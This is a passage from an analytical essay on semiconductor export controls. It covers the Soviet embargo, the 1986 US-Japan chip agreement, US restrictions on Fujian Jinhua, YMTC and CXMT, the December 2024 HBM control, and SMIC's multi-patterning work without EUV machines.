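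A memory plant in Yerevan shows how much these weaknesses mattered even when the embargo did not block a purchase. The Soviet Union bought the whole factory and its documentation from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, an older magnetic technology. The sellers handed it over in December 1976. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its rated capacity for that period. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese machines.

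The CIA estimated that the Soviets were also about five years behind in magnetic-core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetic rings threaded on wires and needs no chip fab. This is an imperfect test, because CoCom also restricted computers and their parts. Still, if a shortage of chipmaking tools had been the main problem, the lag in core memory should have been much shorter.

Copying also caused delay, because an engineer cannot copy a chip until someone else has made it and then needs several years to adapt it to a different factory. Smuggled machines were often out of date. The Allen panel suspected that dependence on old Western equipment had kept the lag from shrinking and might have widened it.

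The Soviet industry also lacked a large civilian market. American chipmakers began by selling to the military too, and *Trade Politics in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) notes that military demand took about half of their shipments in the early 1960s. By 1981 it took only a tenth, because sales of computers and consumer electronics had grown so much. Soviet industry never made this shift. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the country built about 800 computers in 1970, against 16,000 in the United States. High-priority military projects got the computers they needed, but other users had to wait. Making so few chips gave engineers fewer chances to find the causes of defects, and the CIA thought that low volume was holding back their production methods.

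A policy of confinement would restrict a rival to this kind of small, specialised market. But Soviet planners created theirs themselves, by putting the military first and consumers last. The Soviet example therefore shows that an industry can stagnate in such a market, but not that outsiders can force one into it.

The embargo's defenders can reasonably reply that if the lag really fell from ten years to five while thousands of foreign machines were arriving, access to machines must have mattered, and a tighter embargo would have kept the lag longer. The embargo also blocked the usual way of catching up, because Soviet firms could not legally license the best processes or form joint ventures with the companies that owned them. China offers a rough comparison, since the lag that GAO measured there shrank quickly once foreign chipmakers had opened plants. But China also reformed its economy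 over the same years, and the Soviet government might have wasted the same opportunity. The embargo probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway, but nobody can reliably estimate by how many years.

### What the embargo cost

Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, an appendix to the Allen panel's report, puts the controls' cost to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion and the job losses at 188,000. Only $1.4 billion was lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China. The largest item, $5.9 billion, was lost sales to other Western countries, where customers could avoid American licensing by buying from other suppliers. Paperwork, reduced research, denied licences and lost profits accounted for about half a billion dollars each.

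The total is a poor measure of economic loss because it consists mostly of revenue, and the workers and factories that would have filled the lost orders could make something else. The Congressional Research Service (2000) warned against using lost sales in this way for much the same reason. But Finan left out several costs that he could not measure, such as American suppliers permanently losing customers.

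The Defense Department had commissioned its own estimate of the benefits, for which experts examined 79 militarily important exports from some 2,000 applications, most of which the government had rejected. They calculated that getting the goods would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5–1 billion a year, and that NATO would have had to spend a similar amount to counter the resulting weapons. The Allen panel was unconvinced, because the study assumed that buyers who were refused a licence did not get the goods elsewhere and that Soviet industry could have used them well. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the panel's report and its members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

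The two estimates are partly compatible. The Pentagon found its benefits in a few dozen sensitive items, while Finan found most of the costs in less sensitive goods that buyers could get elsewhere. An estimated 94% of licensed trade fell below the threshold for highly critical technology. A much narrower embargo might therefore have kept most of the benefit at a much lower cost. The panel wanted something similar. It accepted that there was a compelling case for controls but thought the existing ones covered too much.

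### The 1986 agreement with Japan

Japanese chipmakers had good engineers, large customers at home and free access to foreign tools. According to the Cato Institute, American companies that made chips for sale had the whole US market for DRAM in 1975 and 5% of it in 1986. Their share of the market for all chips fell less, from 60% to just under 50% between 1975 and 1985, while the Japanese share doubled to 40%. By the end of 1985, Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American companies still making DRAM for sale.

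American chipmakers complained that Japan kept foreign chips out and that its companies were dumping, which in trade law means selling abroad below the home price or below cost. Irwin finds the evidence for both charges weak. The chipmakers could point to past Japanese barriers but not to any current government policy that kept imports out. Only one Japanese company gave the Commerce Department verifiable profit figures for its 64K DRAM, and it had made more than the 8% that the law treated as a fair profit. The chip industry was in a worldwide slump, and Japanese firms were also losing money and laying off workers.

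Japan faced heavy duties and agreed to a settlement on 30 July 1986. Its exporters agreed to report their costs and American sales to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for each company every quarter, with lower minimums for companies with lower costs. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries, because American chipmakers feared losing sales to cheap Japanese chips diverted there. In a secret side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of Japan's chip market within five years.

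Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could raise export prices only by holding back supply. It issued production forecasts to guide how much companies made, and it could delay export licences for companies that ignored them. In February 1987 it told chipmakers to cut output by 10%. The American request for higher prices had led to a cartel. American officials were still dissatisfied with Japan's compliance, and in April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Japanese companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely.

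### Prices and profits

The Commerce Department calculated the first price floors from old cost data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Memory was still cheaper in Asia, and traders were reportedly driving chips into the United States from Canada and Mexico. A car boot could supposedly hold 25,000 chips, so a $2 price difference was worth $50,000 a trip. Later floors were lower, but memory prices rose sharply again in 1988 as demand for computers recovered. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth Flamm that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the price of a $600 computer. American computer makers organised against the price floors and had them removed when the two countries renewed the agreement in 1991.

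Much of the extra money went to the companies the agreement was supposed to restrain. In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, Baldwin (1994) argues that the price floors guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90% of which were Japanese. The floors did not apply in Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors. Baldwin concludes that the floors hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because they ignored the learning curve. Memory makers often price a new chip based on the lower costs they expect once yields improve, and a floor based on past costs prevents this.

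The market-share target has a better record. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5% just before the agreement to 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992, about a year late. Irwin counts this as success on the target's own terms. He also points out that, by the American industry's figures, the foreign share had already been close to 20%, excluding chips that Japanese companies made for themselves. American firms regained first place in world chip sales in 1993, but mainly with microprocessors, which the price floors did not cover. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* gives the agreement little credit for the recovery, and this seems right for memory chips at least.

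### Who gained from restraining Japan

The agreement did not restrict Japan's access to chipmaking tools, and American toolmakers had a strong interest in preserving that access. They opposed the complaint against Japan because they feared it would reduce Japanese investment in new fabs. In 1985 an official of their trade association said that they had no orders from American chipmakers and that Japanese orders were keeping them in business. A tool embargo might have slowed Japan's fabs far more than price floors did, but it could have ruined American toolmakers.

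South Korea's memory makers were among the main beneficiaries of the 1986 agreement. Samsung had entered the DRAM business only in 1983, using a chip design from Micron, and it lost heavily in the slump that followed. The price floors did not apply to Korean companies, which could sell at the higher prices without limiting their output. For example, if established firms can make a chip for $1 and a newcomer's costs are 40% higher, the newcomer loses 40 cents on each chip when competition pushes the price down to $1. If a floor raises the price to $2, the newcomer earns 60 cents per chip, which it can spend on its next fab.

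By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest memory maker, and later in the decade South Korea overtook Japan in DRAM. The agreement was only one of the reasons. The yen rose by more than half against the dollar between 1985 and 1987, which made Japanese exports more expensive whatever MITI did. Korean conglomerates kept building fabs through downturns, and Japanese companies invested less after their country's stock and property markets collapsed in the early 1990s. Japanese memory makers also prospered while the price floors were in force and declined after they ended, which counts against the popular view that the agreement broke Japan's chip industry.

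Korea's rise still matters for any plan to restrain a leading producer, because the sales that producer gives up may go to a third country instead of the one that imposed the restraint. American chipmakers never recovered the memory market. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998, and within a few years Micron was the only large American company still making DRAM. Washington could accept Korea's gains because South Korea was an ally. The United States and the allies that make chipmaking tools now disagree over the same question of who takes over the lost business.

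## Memory plants: Fujian Jinhua, YMTC and CXMT

South Korea broke into memory chips while Washington was restraining Japan. Thirty years later China tried to break in too, with state money behind three companies. Fujian Jinhua and CXMT set out to make DRAM, and YMTC makes NAND flash. The United States cut Jinhua off from American tools in 2018, when the company was still making trial chips. It put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, when YMTC's flash memory was close to the best in the world. CXMT has mostly faced only the general rules on advanced Chinese fabs. YMTC and CXMT have since become large suppliers, but Jinhua has not. The details of these cases only partly support the conclusion that denial works on a company that has not started production and fails on one that has.

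### Jinhua before volume production

Fujian's provincial government owned Jinhua. Clarke (2018), in *US ban set to thwart Chinese DRAM entry*, put the eventual cost of its fab at $5.3 billion and the planned output at 60,000 wafers a month on a 32 nm process. That process was far behind the frontier, and the 18 nm limit that BIS set for DRAM in 2022 would not have covered a plant using it. Jinhua relied on engineers from United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that was developing the technology under a licensing agreement and had about 300 people on the project.

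Micron sued both companies in a California federal court in December 2017. According to Lawfare, it accused them of luring engineers away from its Taiwanese operations with raises and bonuses, and said the engineers had taken about 900 files with them. UMC sued Micron in China the next month for infringing its patents. It won an interim ban on Chinese sales of 26 types of Micron memory products, eeNews Europe reported.

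The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. Suppliers then needed a licence to send Jinhua any item under American jurisdiction, and applications faced a presumption of denial, according to the International Trade Compliance Update (2018). The official reason was partly commercial. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) argued that the plant's output, which probably relied on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American companies that supply memory for military systems. A Washington trade lawyer called this use of the list unprecedented, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*. That autumn the Justice Department also brought criminal charges against Jinhua and UMC over Micron's trade secrets.

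Applied Materials' engineers packed up on the day of the announcement, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), and Lam Research and KLA recalled theirs. Even ASML, a Dutch company, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second line. A new fab needs toolmakers' engineers more than an established one does, because they install the machines and adjust them until the line produces working chips.

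UMC then began to withdraw. Clarke's *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture* reported that UMC was moving about 140 of the team's 300 engineers to other work. UMC later dissolved the team. In early 2019, Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that Jinhua had given up on DRAM and would halt production by March, when its imported materials ran out. McGuire writes that Jinhua "nearly went out of business", so it evidently survived in some form, but it never became a significant memory maker.

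Stopping Jinhua cost American companies very little. If tools made up 75% of the fab's $5.3 billion cost and toolmakers earned a 30% margin (an illustrative figure), they would have made about $1.2 billion in profit from the whole plant, and they had already delivered part of the order.

Micron and Jinhua dropped all their lawsuits against each other in a global settlement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the criminal case without a jury, found Jinhua not guilty. Bloomberg reported that prosecutors had failed to prove that the company misappropriated Micron's data. The verdict did not clear the whole venture, since UMC had pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. But it came more than five years after the export ban had wrecked Jinhua's plans. The government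 needs only reasonable cause to put a company on the Entity List, and a listing can ruin a new fab long before a court examines the evidence. Defenders of the listing can answer that its legal ground was a risk to national security rather than theft, and that waiting for a verdict would have let Jinhua finish the plant.

### YMTC after the Entity List

YMTC had working production lines and its own technology when BIS listed it. Tsinghua Unigroup, the Hubei provincial government and China's national chip fund set it up in 2016, according to Nikkei Asia's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* (2026). By 2022 it was one of the few companies mass-producing NAND with 232 layers, as Caixin Global's *Yangtze Memory's Parent Restructures to Pave Way for IPO Amid Sanctions Pressures* (2025) notes. Apple approved YMTC's chips that year and planned to buy them, but suspended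 the plan under political pressure in the United States. The October 2022 rule, with its limit of 128 layers, already covered YMTC's fabs when BIS added the company to the Entity List in December.

YMTC's parent lost money in the first nine months of 2023, but this is weak evidence that the controls hurt it, since memory prices had collapsed everywhere. By 2026 YMTC's two fabs in Wuhan could process about 200,000 wafers a month. A third fab, due to open late that year, would add 100,000 at full capacity, and YMTC planned two more of the same size, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*. If all three reach full capacity, YMTC will be able to process about two and a half times as many wafers as it could with two fabs.

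More than half of the tools in YMTC's third fab are Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, Chinese officials have been rejecting most plans for new fabs that fall below half, under an unpublished rule. The target is easier to reach in a NAND fab. Adding layers does not require finer printing, so the same lithography machines can be used for chips with 128, 232 or more than 300 layers. The hard part is etching narrow holes straight down through a stack 7 to 10 microns thick, and Chinese toolmakers are much better at etching and deposition than at lithography. DIGITIMES reported that YMTC has worked more closely with one of them, AMEC, since the listing.

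YMTC's design has also let it add layers with the equipment it already has, according to 권 (2026) in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*. The company makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, using the most suitable process for each, then bonds the two together. It still imports its lithography machines.

YMTC's market share has grown quickly. The research firm Counterpoint ranked it third in the world by NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung and SK hynix. In August Counterpoint put YMTC's share at 14%, and in October at 16.5%. YMTC ranked fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centres use.

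YMTC's technology has advanced more slowly than its shipments. According to TweakTown's *China's YMTC has climbed to third place in global NAND flash shipments* (2026), the company was mass-producing 267-layer chips in 2026, 15% more layers than in 2022, and expected to pass 300 the next year. SK hynix started mass production of 321-layer NAND in late 2024. Layer counts are a rough measure, since density also depends on how closely the cells sit, but by this measure YMTC was level with the leaders and is now more than two years behind. Supporters of the controls can fairly cite that gap, though critics can point to YMTC's rise to third place in global shipments.

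YMTC's profits are less informative than either. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 47 billion yuan, nearly five times the figure a year earlier, according to Baptista's (2026) report on its parent's prospectus. But average prices were 173% above their 2025 level because data centres were buying so much storage, and YMTC shipped only 22% more bits in the second quarter than a year before. Most of the extra revenue therefore came from higher prices, which would have helped any company with working fabs.

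The denial was also far from complete. McGuire, drawing on the House Select Committee's investigation, says YMTC was among the thirty largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker in 2022–24. Some of those purchases must date from before the listing. XMC, a foundry that YMTC controls, is also listed, but under a more lenient licensing policy.

### CXMT and ordinary DRAM

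CXMT started in Hefei in 2016 and was still not on the Entity List in November 2025, although the limits on US persons applied to its advanced fabs. McGuire complains that its absence from the list makes the controls on equipment and technical support much harder to enforce. In June 2026 the Pentagon put a CXMT subsidiary on its list of Chinese military companies. In its stock market listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), CXMT told investors that this would not seriously affect its operations.

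The same document shows how expensive it is to enter the DRAM business, even with access to foreign tools. CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, then made its first annual profit of 1.9 billion in 2025. It kept building throughout, and the book value of its fixed assets rose from 84.5 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 183 billion at the end of 2025. State investors, including the national chip fund, own large stakes in the company.

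DRAM prices then rose sharply. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan, more than eight times that of a year earlier, according to 王's *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (2026). CXMT attributes the shortage partly to AI and partly to the largest producers reassigning their factories, and it warns investors that such price rises cannot last. Its share of world DRAM sales was 7.67% in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 10%, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), making CXMT the fourth-largest supplier in a market that three companies had long dominated.

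### How high-bandwidth memory is made

CXMT is much further behind in HBM. To make HBM, a manufacturer etches tiny holes through each DRAM die, an individual chip on a wafer, and fills them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It grinds the wafers thin, stacks eight or twelve dies with their wires aligned, and bonds them on top of a base die that handles traffic with the processor. Each stack sits beside the processor in the same package, close enough for a connection with a thousand or more data lines.

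AI chips need that connection because a processor can calculate only as fast as the numbers arrive. A language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, occupies 140 gigabytes, and the processor has to read nearly all of it to write one word-piece for one user. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* describes an HBM3E design that is meant to deliver 960 gigabytes a second per stack. Six such stacks could supply the whole model in about 24 milliseconds, while six ordinary PC memory modules, at roughly 50 gigabytes a second each, would take almost half a second. When the processor serves many users at once, each reading can be used for all of them, but it still spends much of its time waiting if its memory is slow.

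Stacking makes yield a serious problem, because one bad die or joint can ruin a stack. In a twelve-layer design, 69% of stacks will work if each layer has a 97% chance of being sound, but only 25% will if that chance is 89%. HBM also takes up a lot of silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* puts an HBM3 die at three or four times the size of an ordinary DRAM die.

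### The December 2024 control

Before December 2024, a Chinese designer of AI chips could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK hynix and package it with a processor made elsewhere. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this by requiring a licence for the HBM stacks themselves, including those made abroad with American technology. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a limit that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. A stack that delivers 960 gigabytes a second from about 120 square millimetres, for example, reaches 8 on this measure. The same package of controls also covered 24 types of chipmaking tool and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, so China lost access to foreign HBM and to some of the equipment for making its own at the same time.

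CXMT had already begun making HBM2, an older version, ahead of schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. At the time, analysts estimated that CXMT was three to four years behind the leaders. It was aiming to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech reported that it had not yet ordered what it needed for mass production. CXMT has since begun making small quantities of the next version, HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

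SK hynix started mass production of HBM3E in 2024, and CXMT reached the same product about two years later. As with Soviet microprocessors, comparing first deliveries understates the lag. The Investor reported that Samsung and SK hynix had moved on to HBM4 by 2026 and were sending customers samples of its successor by mid-year. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that CXMT's HBM3E yields were only 20% to 30% in October. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts SK hynix's at roughly 70%.

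If those yields refer to finished stacks and an HBM3E die is about 3.5 times the size of an ordinary one, each die in a working CXMT stack uses as much silicon as 14 ordinary dies, compared with five at SK hynix. CXMT therefore gives up a lot of ordinary memory, at a time of record prices, for each stack it can sell. It was still converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, according to a Korean report cited in Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*.

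A company facing Korean competition would probably not go into production with three-quarters of its stacks failing. CXMT can, because Chinese AI chip designers have few other places to buy HBM. CXMT sent samples to Cambricon and to Alibaba's chip unit in October. Guaranteed customers at home are letting it gain experience, as they did for the Japanese firms in Baldwin and Krugman's simulation. The HBM control has therefore cut China's supply for now, but it is also helping CXMT learn to make HBM. Which effect is larger depends on how fast CXMT's yields rise, and the tool controls are meant to keep them low.

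### Timing and completeness

Timing probably mattered a great deal to Jinhua, which was cut off before it had a working line. A company with a working line keeps its machines, engineers and sales when a government cuts it off, and it can replace foreign tools one at a time. YMTC can run some wafers through a new Chinese etching machine and others through the old one, and any difference in yield points to the new machine. Jinhua would have had to make hundreds of unfamiliar machines work together with no good wafers for comparison. Chinese toolmakers were also weaker in 2018 than they were by the time YMTC needed them. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the later controls have mainly sped up the use of Chinese equipment, and reports that local firms now supply 40% of China's market for etching and deposition tools.

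But Jinhua also faced the most complete denial of the three. Within a few months it lost American tools, Dutch engineers, imported materials and its technology partner, UMC. UMC was facing criminal charges and might have left even if tool shipments had continued. YMTC kept many of its foreign suppliers. Nobody can tell from these cases whether either company would have survived the restrictions the other faced.

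Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the American government did not choose them at random. It listed YMTC after the company had succeeded, so a company listed late was bound to be stronger. The companies also make different products. NAND depends less on fine lithography than DRAM does, which may explain more of YMTC's resilience than its head start does. YMTC faced tighter restrictions than CXMT but has a larger share of the NAND market than CXMT has of the DRAM market, so the severity of the restrictions alone does not predict the results.

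CXMT offers a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the same managers and owners run both its ordinary DRAM and its HBM businesses. It has a tenth of the world market for ordinary DRAM but is struggling to produce a two-year-old version of HBM. The December 2024 control cannot explain all of that difference, because CXMT was already behind in HBM before BIS acted and the Korean companies had years of practice in stacking chips. Still, in HBM the United States acted before CXMT had an advanced line running.

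CXMT's success in ordinary DRAM also limits what the Jinhua case can prove, because a ban on one company delays a country only if no other company can take its place. Washington wanted to protect American memory makers from a state-backed Chinese competitor, and it stopped Jinhua at a small cost. Eight years later, Micron faces a much larger state-backed competitor in CXMT, which spent those years building fabs with foreign tools.

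## SMIC without extreme ultraviolet lithography

YMTC can add layers to its flash memory without finer printing, but a maker of logic chips cannot avoid finer printing as easily, because its progress depends on fitting more transistors into the same area. SMIC has had to do this without the EUV machines that its main competitors use. The EUV ban is the longest-running and most complete denial of a single tool in the campaign against China's fabs.

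### How the Dutch came to withhold the machine

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to a Nikkei report cited in Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. The machine cost about $150 million, and the Dutch government granted an export licence. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a legal way to block the sale. Their rules covered a foreign machine bound for China if American components made up more than 25% of its value. A Commerce Department audit found that this machine was below the threshold, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times from late 2018, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019.

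The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. Shortly afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence. It refused to discuss the case in public, but in January 2020 the American ambassador confirmed that the United States had pressed it to refuse the licence (DutchNews.nl, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020). ASML was still waiting for an answer to its new application.

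The refusal cost ASML little, because it could still sell older machines to China. In October 2023, the United States cut the 25% threshold for certain lithography machines to zero, which gave it the legal power it had lacked, according to Fuller (2023), a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School.

SMIC seems to have been counting on getting an EUV machine. In December 2020 Chinese websites published a resignation letter attributed to its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, and SMIC said it was trying to reach him, according to Bloomberg's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). The letter, translated in Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, says that SMIC had finished developing its 7 nm process and would start trial production the following April. It adds that work was under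 way on the eight hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm, but that full development had to wait for the EUV machine. If the letter is genuine, SMIC planned to reach 7 nm with immersion DUV and to use EUV for everything after that.

### How multi-patterning works

Immersion DUV has a half-pitch limit of about 36 nm, so a single exposure cannot print lines that repeat at intervals shorter than about 72 nm. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process repeat every 32.5 nm.

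The simplest way past the limit is to print every second line, etch those lines, and then print the rest between them. Each exposure only has to print lines 80 nm apart to produce lines 40 nm apart. But the second exposure must line up with the first. If the gaps between lines should be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps will alternate between 16 nm and 24 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning gets two lines from one exposure, so it has no second set of lines to misplace:

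1. The fab prints lines 80 nm apart and etches them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine coats everything with an even film, including the sides of the lines.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down, which removes the film from flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides.
4. The fab removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each one, now 40 nm apart, and guide the final etch.

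Repeating the last three steps, with the walls as the new lines, halves the spacing again. This is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The films can make only long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures. Each cut must line up with the existing pattern. SMIC now appears to expose some layers up to four times, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

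*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports what the research firm SemiAnalysis found when it cut open a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030. SMIC made the chip with N+3, the third of its 7 nm-class processes after N+1 and N+2. The chip's transistor fins are about 32 nm apart, which is consistent with printing lines 128 nm apart and halving the spacing twice.

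SMIC's wires take more work to print in N+3 than in N+2. In N+2 the lowest wires are about 40 nm apart, so double patterning is enough. In N+3 they are 32.5 nm apart, below double patterning's 36 nm limit, and the measurements suggest quadruple patterning. The next two layers of wires, at 38 and 40 nm, still need only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC would have to shrink the spacing in those two layers to about 36 and 35 nm to match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, and would probably need quadruple patterning for both. The formula gives a limit of about 20 nm for a single EUV exposure, so an EUV machine could in principle print any of these layers in one pass, although in practice fabs stay well above that limit.

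### What the extra passes cost

Each added exposure takes time on the lithography machine, usually the most expensive tool in the fab. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, who want much tighter controls, estimate this added time in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and with immersion DUV the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. They conclude that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion lithography per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

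The step count roughly supports this. If 12 of 80 layers need four exposures instead of one, the total number of exposures rises from 80 to 116, or by 45%. Hours on immersion machines would rise by a larger percentage, because the coarsest layers can be exposed on cheaper machines. A fab can make up for the lost throughput by adding machines, if it can still buy them.

Machines that align exposures accurately are harder to buy. The lowest wires in the Kirin 9030 are between 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm. A cut meant to end in the middle of a gap can miss by only about 5 nm before it damages the next wire, and that margin has to cover errors in both the size and position of the cut. According to Fuller, the Dutch export controls of 2023 restricted immersion machines that align exposures to within 1.5 nm, and the American revision that October extended the limit to 2.4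 nm.

Extra passes also lower the yield. Suppose 12 layers each need three more exposures, and each exposure takes four steps, such as coating, printing, etching and cleaning. That adds 144 steps. If a chip has a 99.9% chance of surviving each added step, those steps alone ruin about 13% of the chips.

### From yield to cost

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², so about 450 of them fit on a 300 mm wafer. Assume that a fab with EUV can process a wafer for $10,000 and that 80% of the chips work (both figures are illustrative). It gets 360 good chips at $28 each. Now suppose that multi-patterning raises the cost of the wafer by 45%, to $14,500. The price of a good chip then depends on the yield:

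| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 360 | $40 |
| 50% | 225 | $64 |
| 20% | 90 | $161 |

The 20% row corresponds to the most pessimistic published estimate. Fedasiuk and Torres cite figures for SMIC's 5 nm process, which was still in development, that put its cost at 40 to 50% above TSMC's and its yield as low as 20%. The two figures are consistent only if the extra cost is per wafer, because a fab with a 20% yield must spend several times as much as TSMC on each good chip if TSMC's yield is anywhere near 80%.

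Other estimates are vaguer and more favourable. In 2023 SemiAnalysis called SMIC's yield on N+2 good. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at the teardown firm TechInsights, expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3, according to 3DTested. Published estimates therefore range from good to one working chip in five, but they refer to different processes. Outsiders also have to infer yields, because a teardown examines only chips that worked.

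Yield also depends on the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with none is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A process that yields 80% of 140 mm² phone chips would then yield 38% of 600 mm² AI processors, and one that yields 50% of the phone chips would yield 5% of the AI processors. The actual loss is smaller because real defects cluster and designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, but a yield that Huawei can tolerate in phone chips could still be far too low for AI processors.

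Huawei can probably tolerate a low yield for phone chips. The cheapest Mate 90 model uses a Kirin 9030 and costs 5,999 yuan, or about $850, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. Even in the worst row of the table, the chip would add about $130 to the cost of making the phone. That would take a large part of the profit, but Huawei cannot buy a better chip from TSMC.

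### The chips SMIC has made

SMIC's first 7 nm chips turned up in 2022, when analysts found one in a Bitcoin mining machine. A mining chip is a relatively easy first product because it is small and repeats one simple circuit many times.

A phone processor is much harder to make. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5 nm process, until American controls cut it off in late 2020. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale in 2023, used the Kirin 9000S, a processor SMIC made on N+2. SemiAnalysis compared one of the chip's cores with the same core in a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a 4 nm-class process, and found that speed and power use were almost equal. It attributed this partly to problems at Samsung, and judged that the Kirin 9000S would have been near the front of the market in 2021. This was a remarkable recovery, though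 N+2 was less advanced than the 5 nm process Huawei had used in 2020.

After two more Kirin chips on N+2, SMIC moved to N+3 for the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. It reduced the spacing of the transistor gates and the height of each row of circuits by 9.5% each, which fits about 22% more transistors in the same area. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV, has 107.7 million. The wires in N+3's lowest layer are closer together than the 36 nm spacing in Intel's latest laptop chips. Ahmad and Wagner made that comparison their headline and then called it cherry-picked, because a chip's density and speed depend on all its layers.

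The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier but is less efficient. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Ahmad and Wagner blame both Huawei's core designs and SMIC's process, so the controls on tools do not explain the whole difference.

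In October 2026 Huawei released the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks one die on another. Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, explained in a paper quoted in Guancha's *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (2026) that going beyond 7 nm requires EUV, which Huawei cannot get, so it has to find another way. Stacking shortens the wires between parts of the chip, which saves time and power. Huawei says the chip's AI unit uses 66% less power than its predecessor's at equal performance.

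Huawei also claims a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) describes the process node as the same. Huawei's way of counting gives higher figures than Ahmad and Wagner's, and Huawei divides the transistors in both dies by the area of one. Each square millimetre of silicon therefore holds about 119 million, 23% fewer than before, and SMIC has to make much more silicon for each phone.

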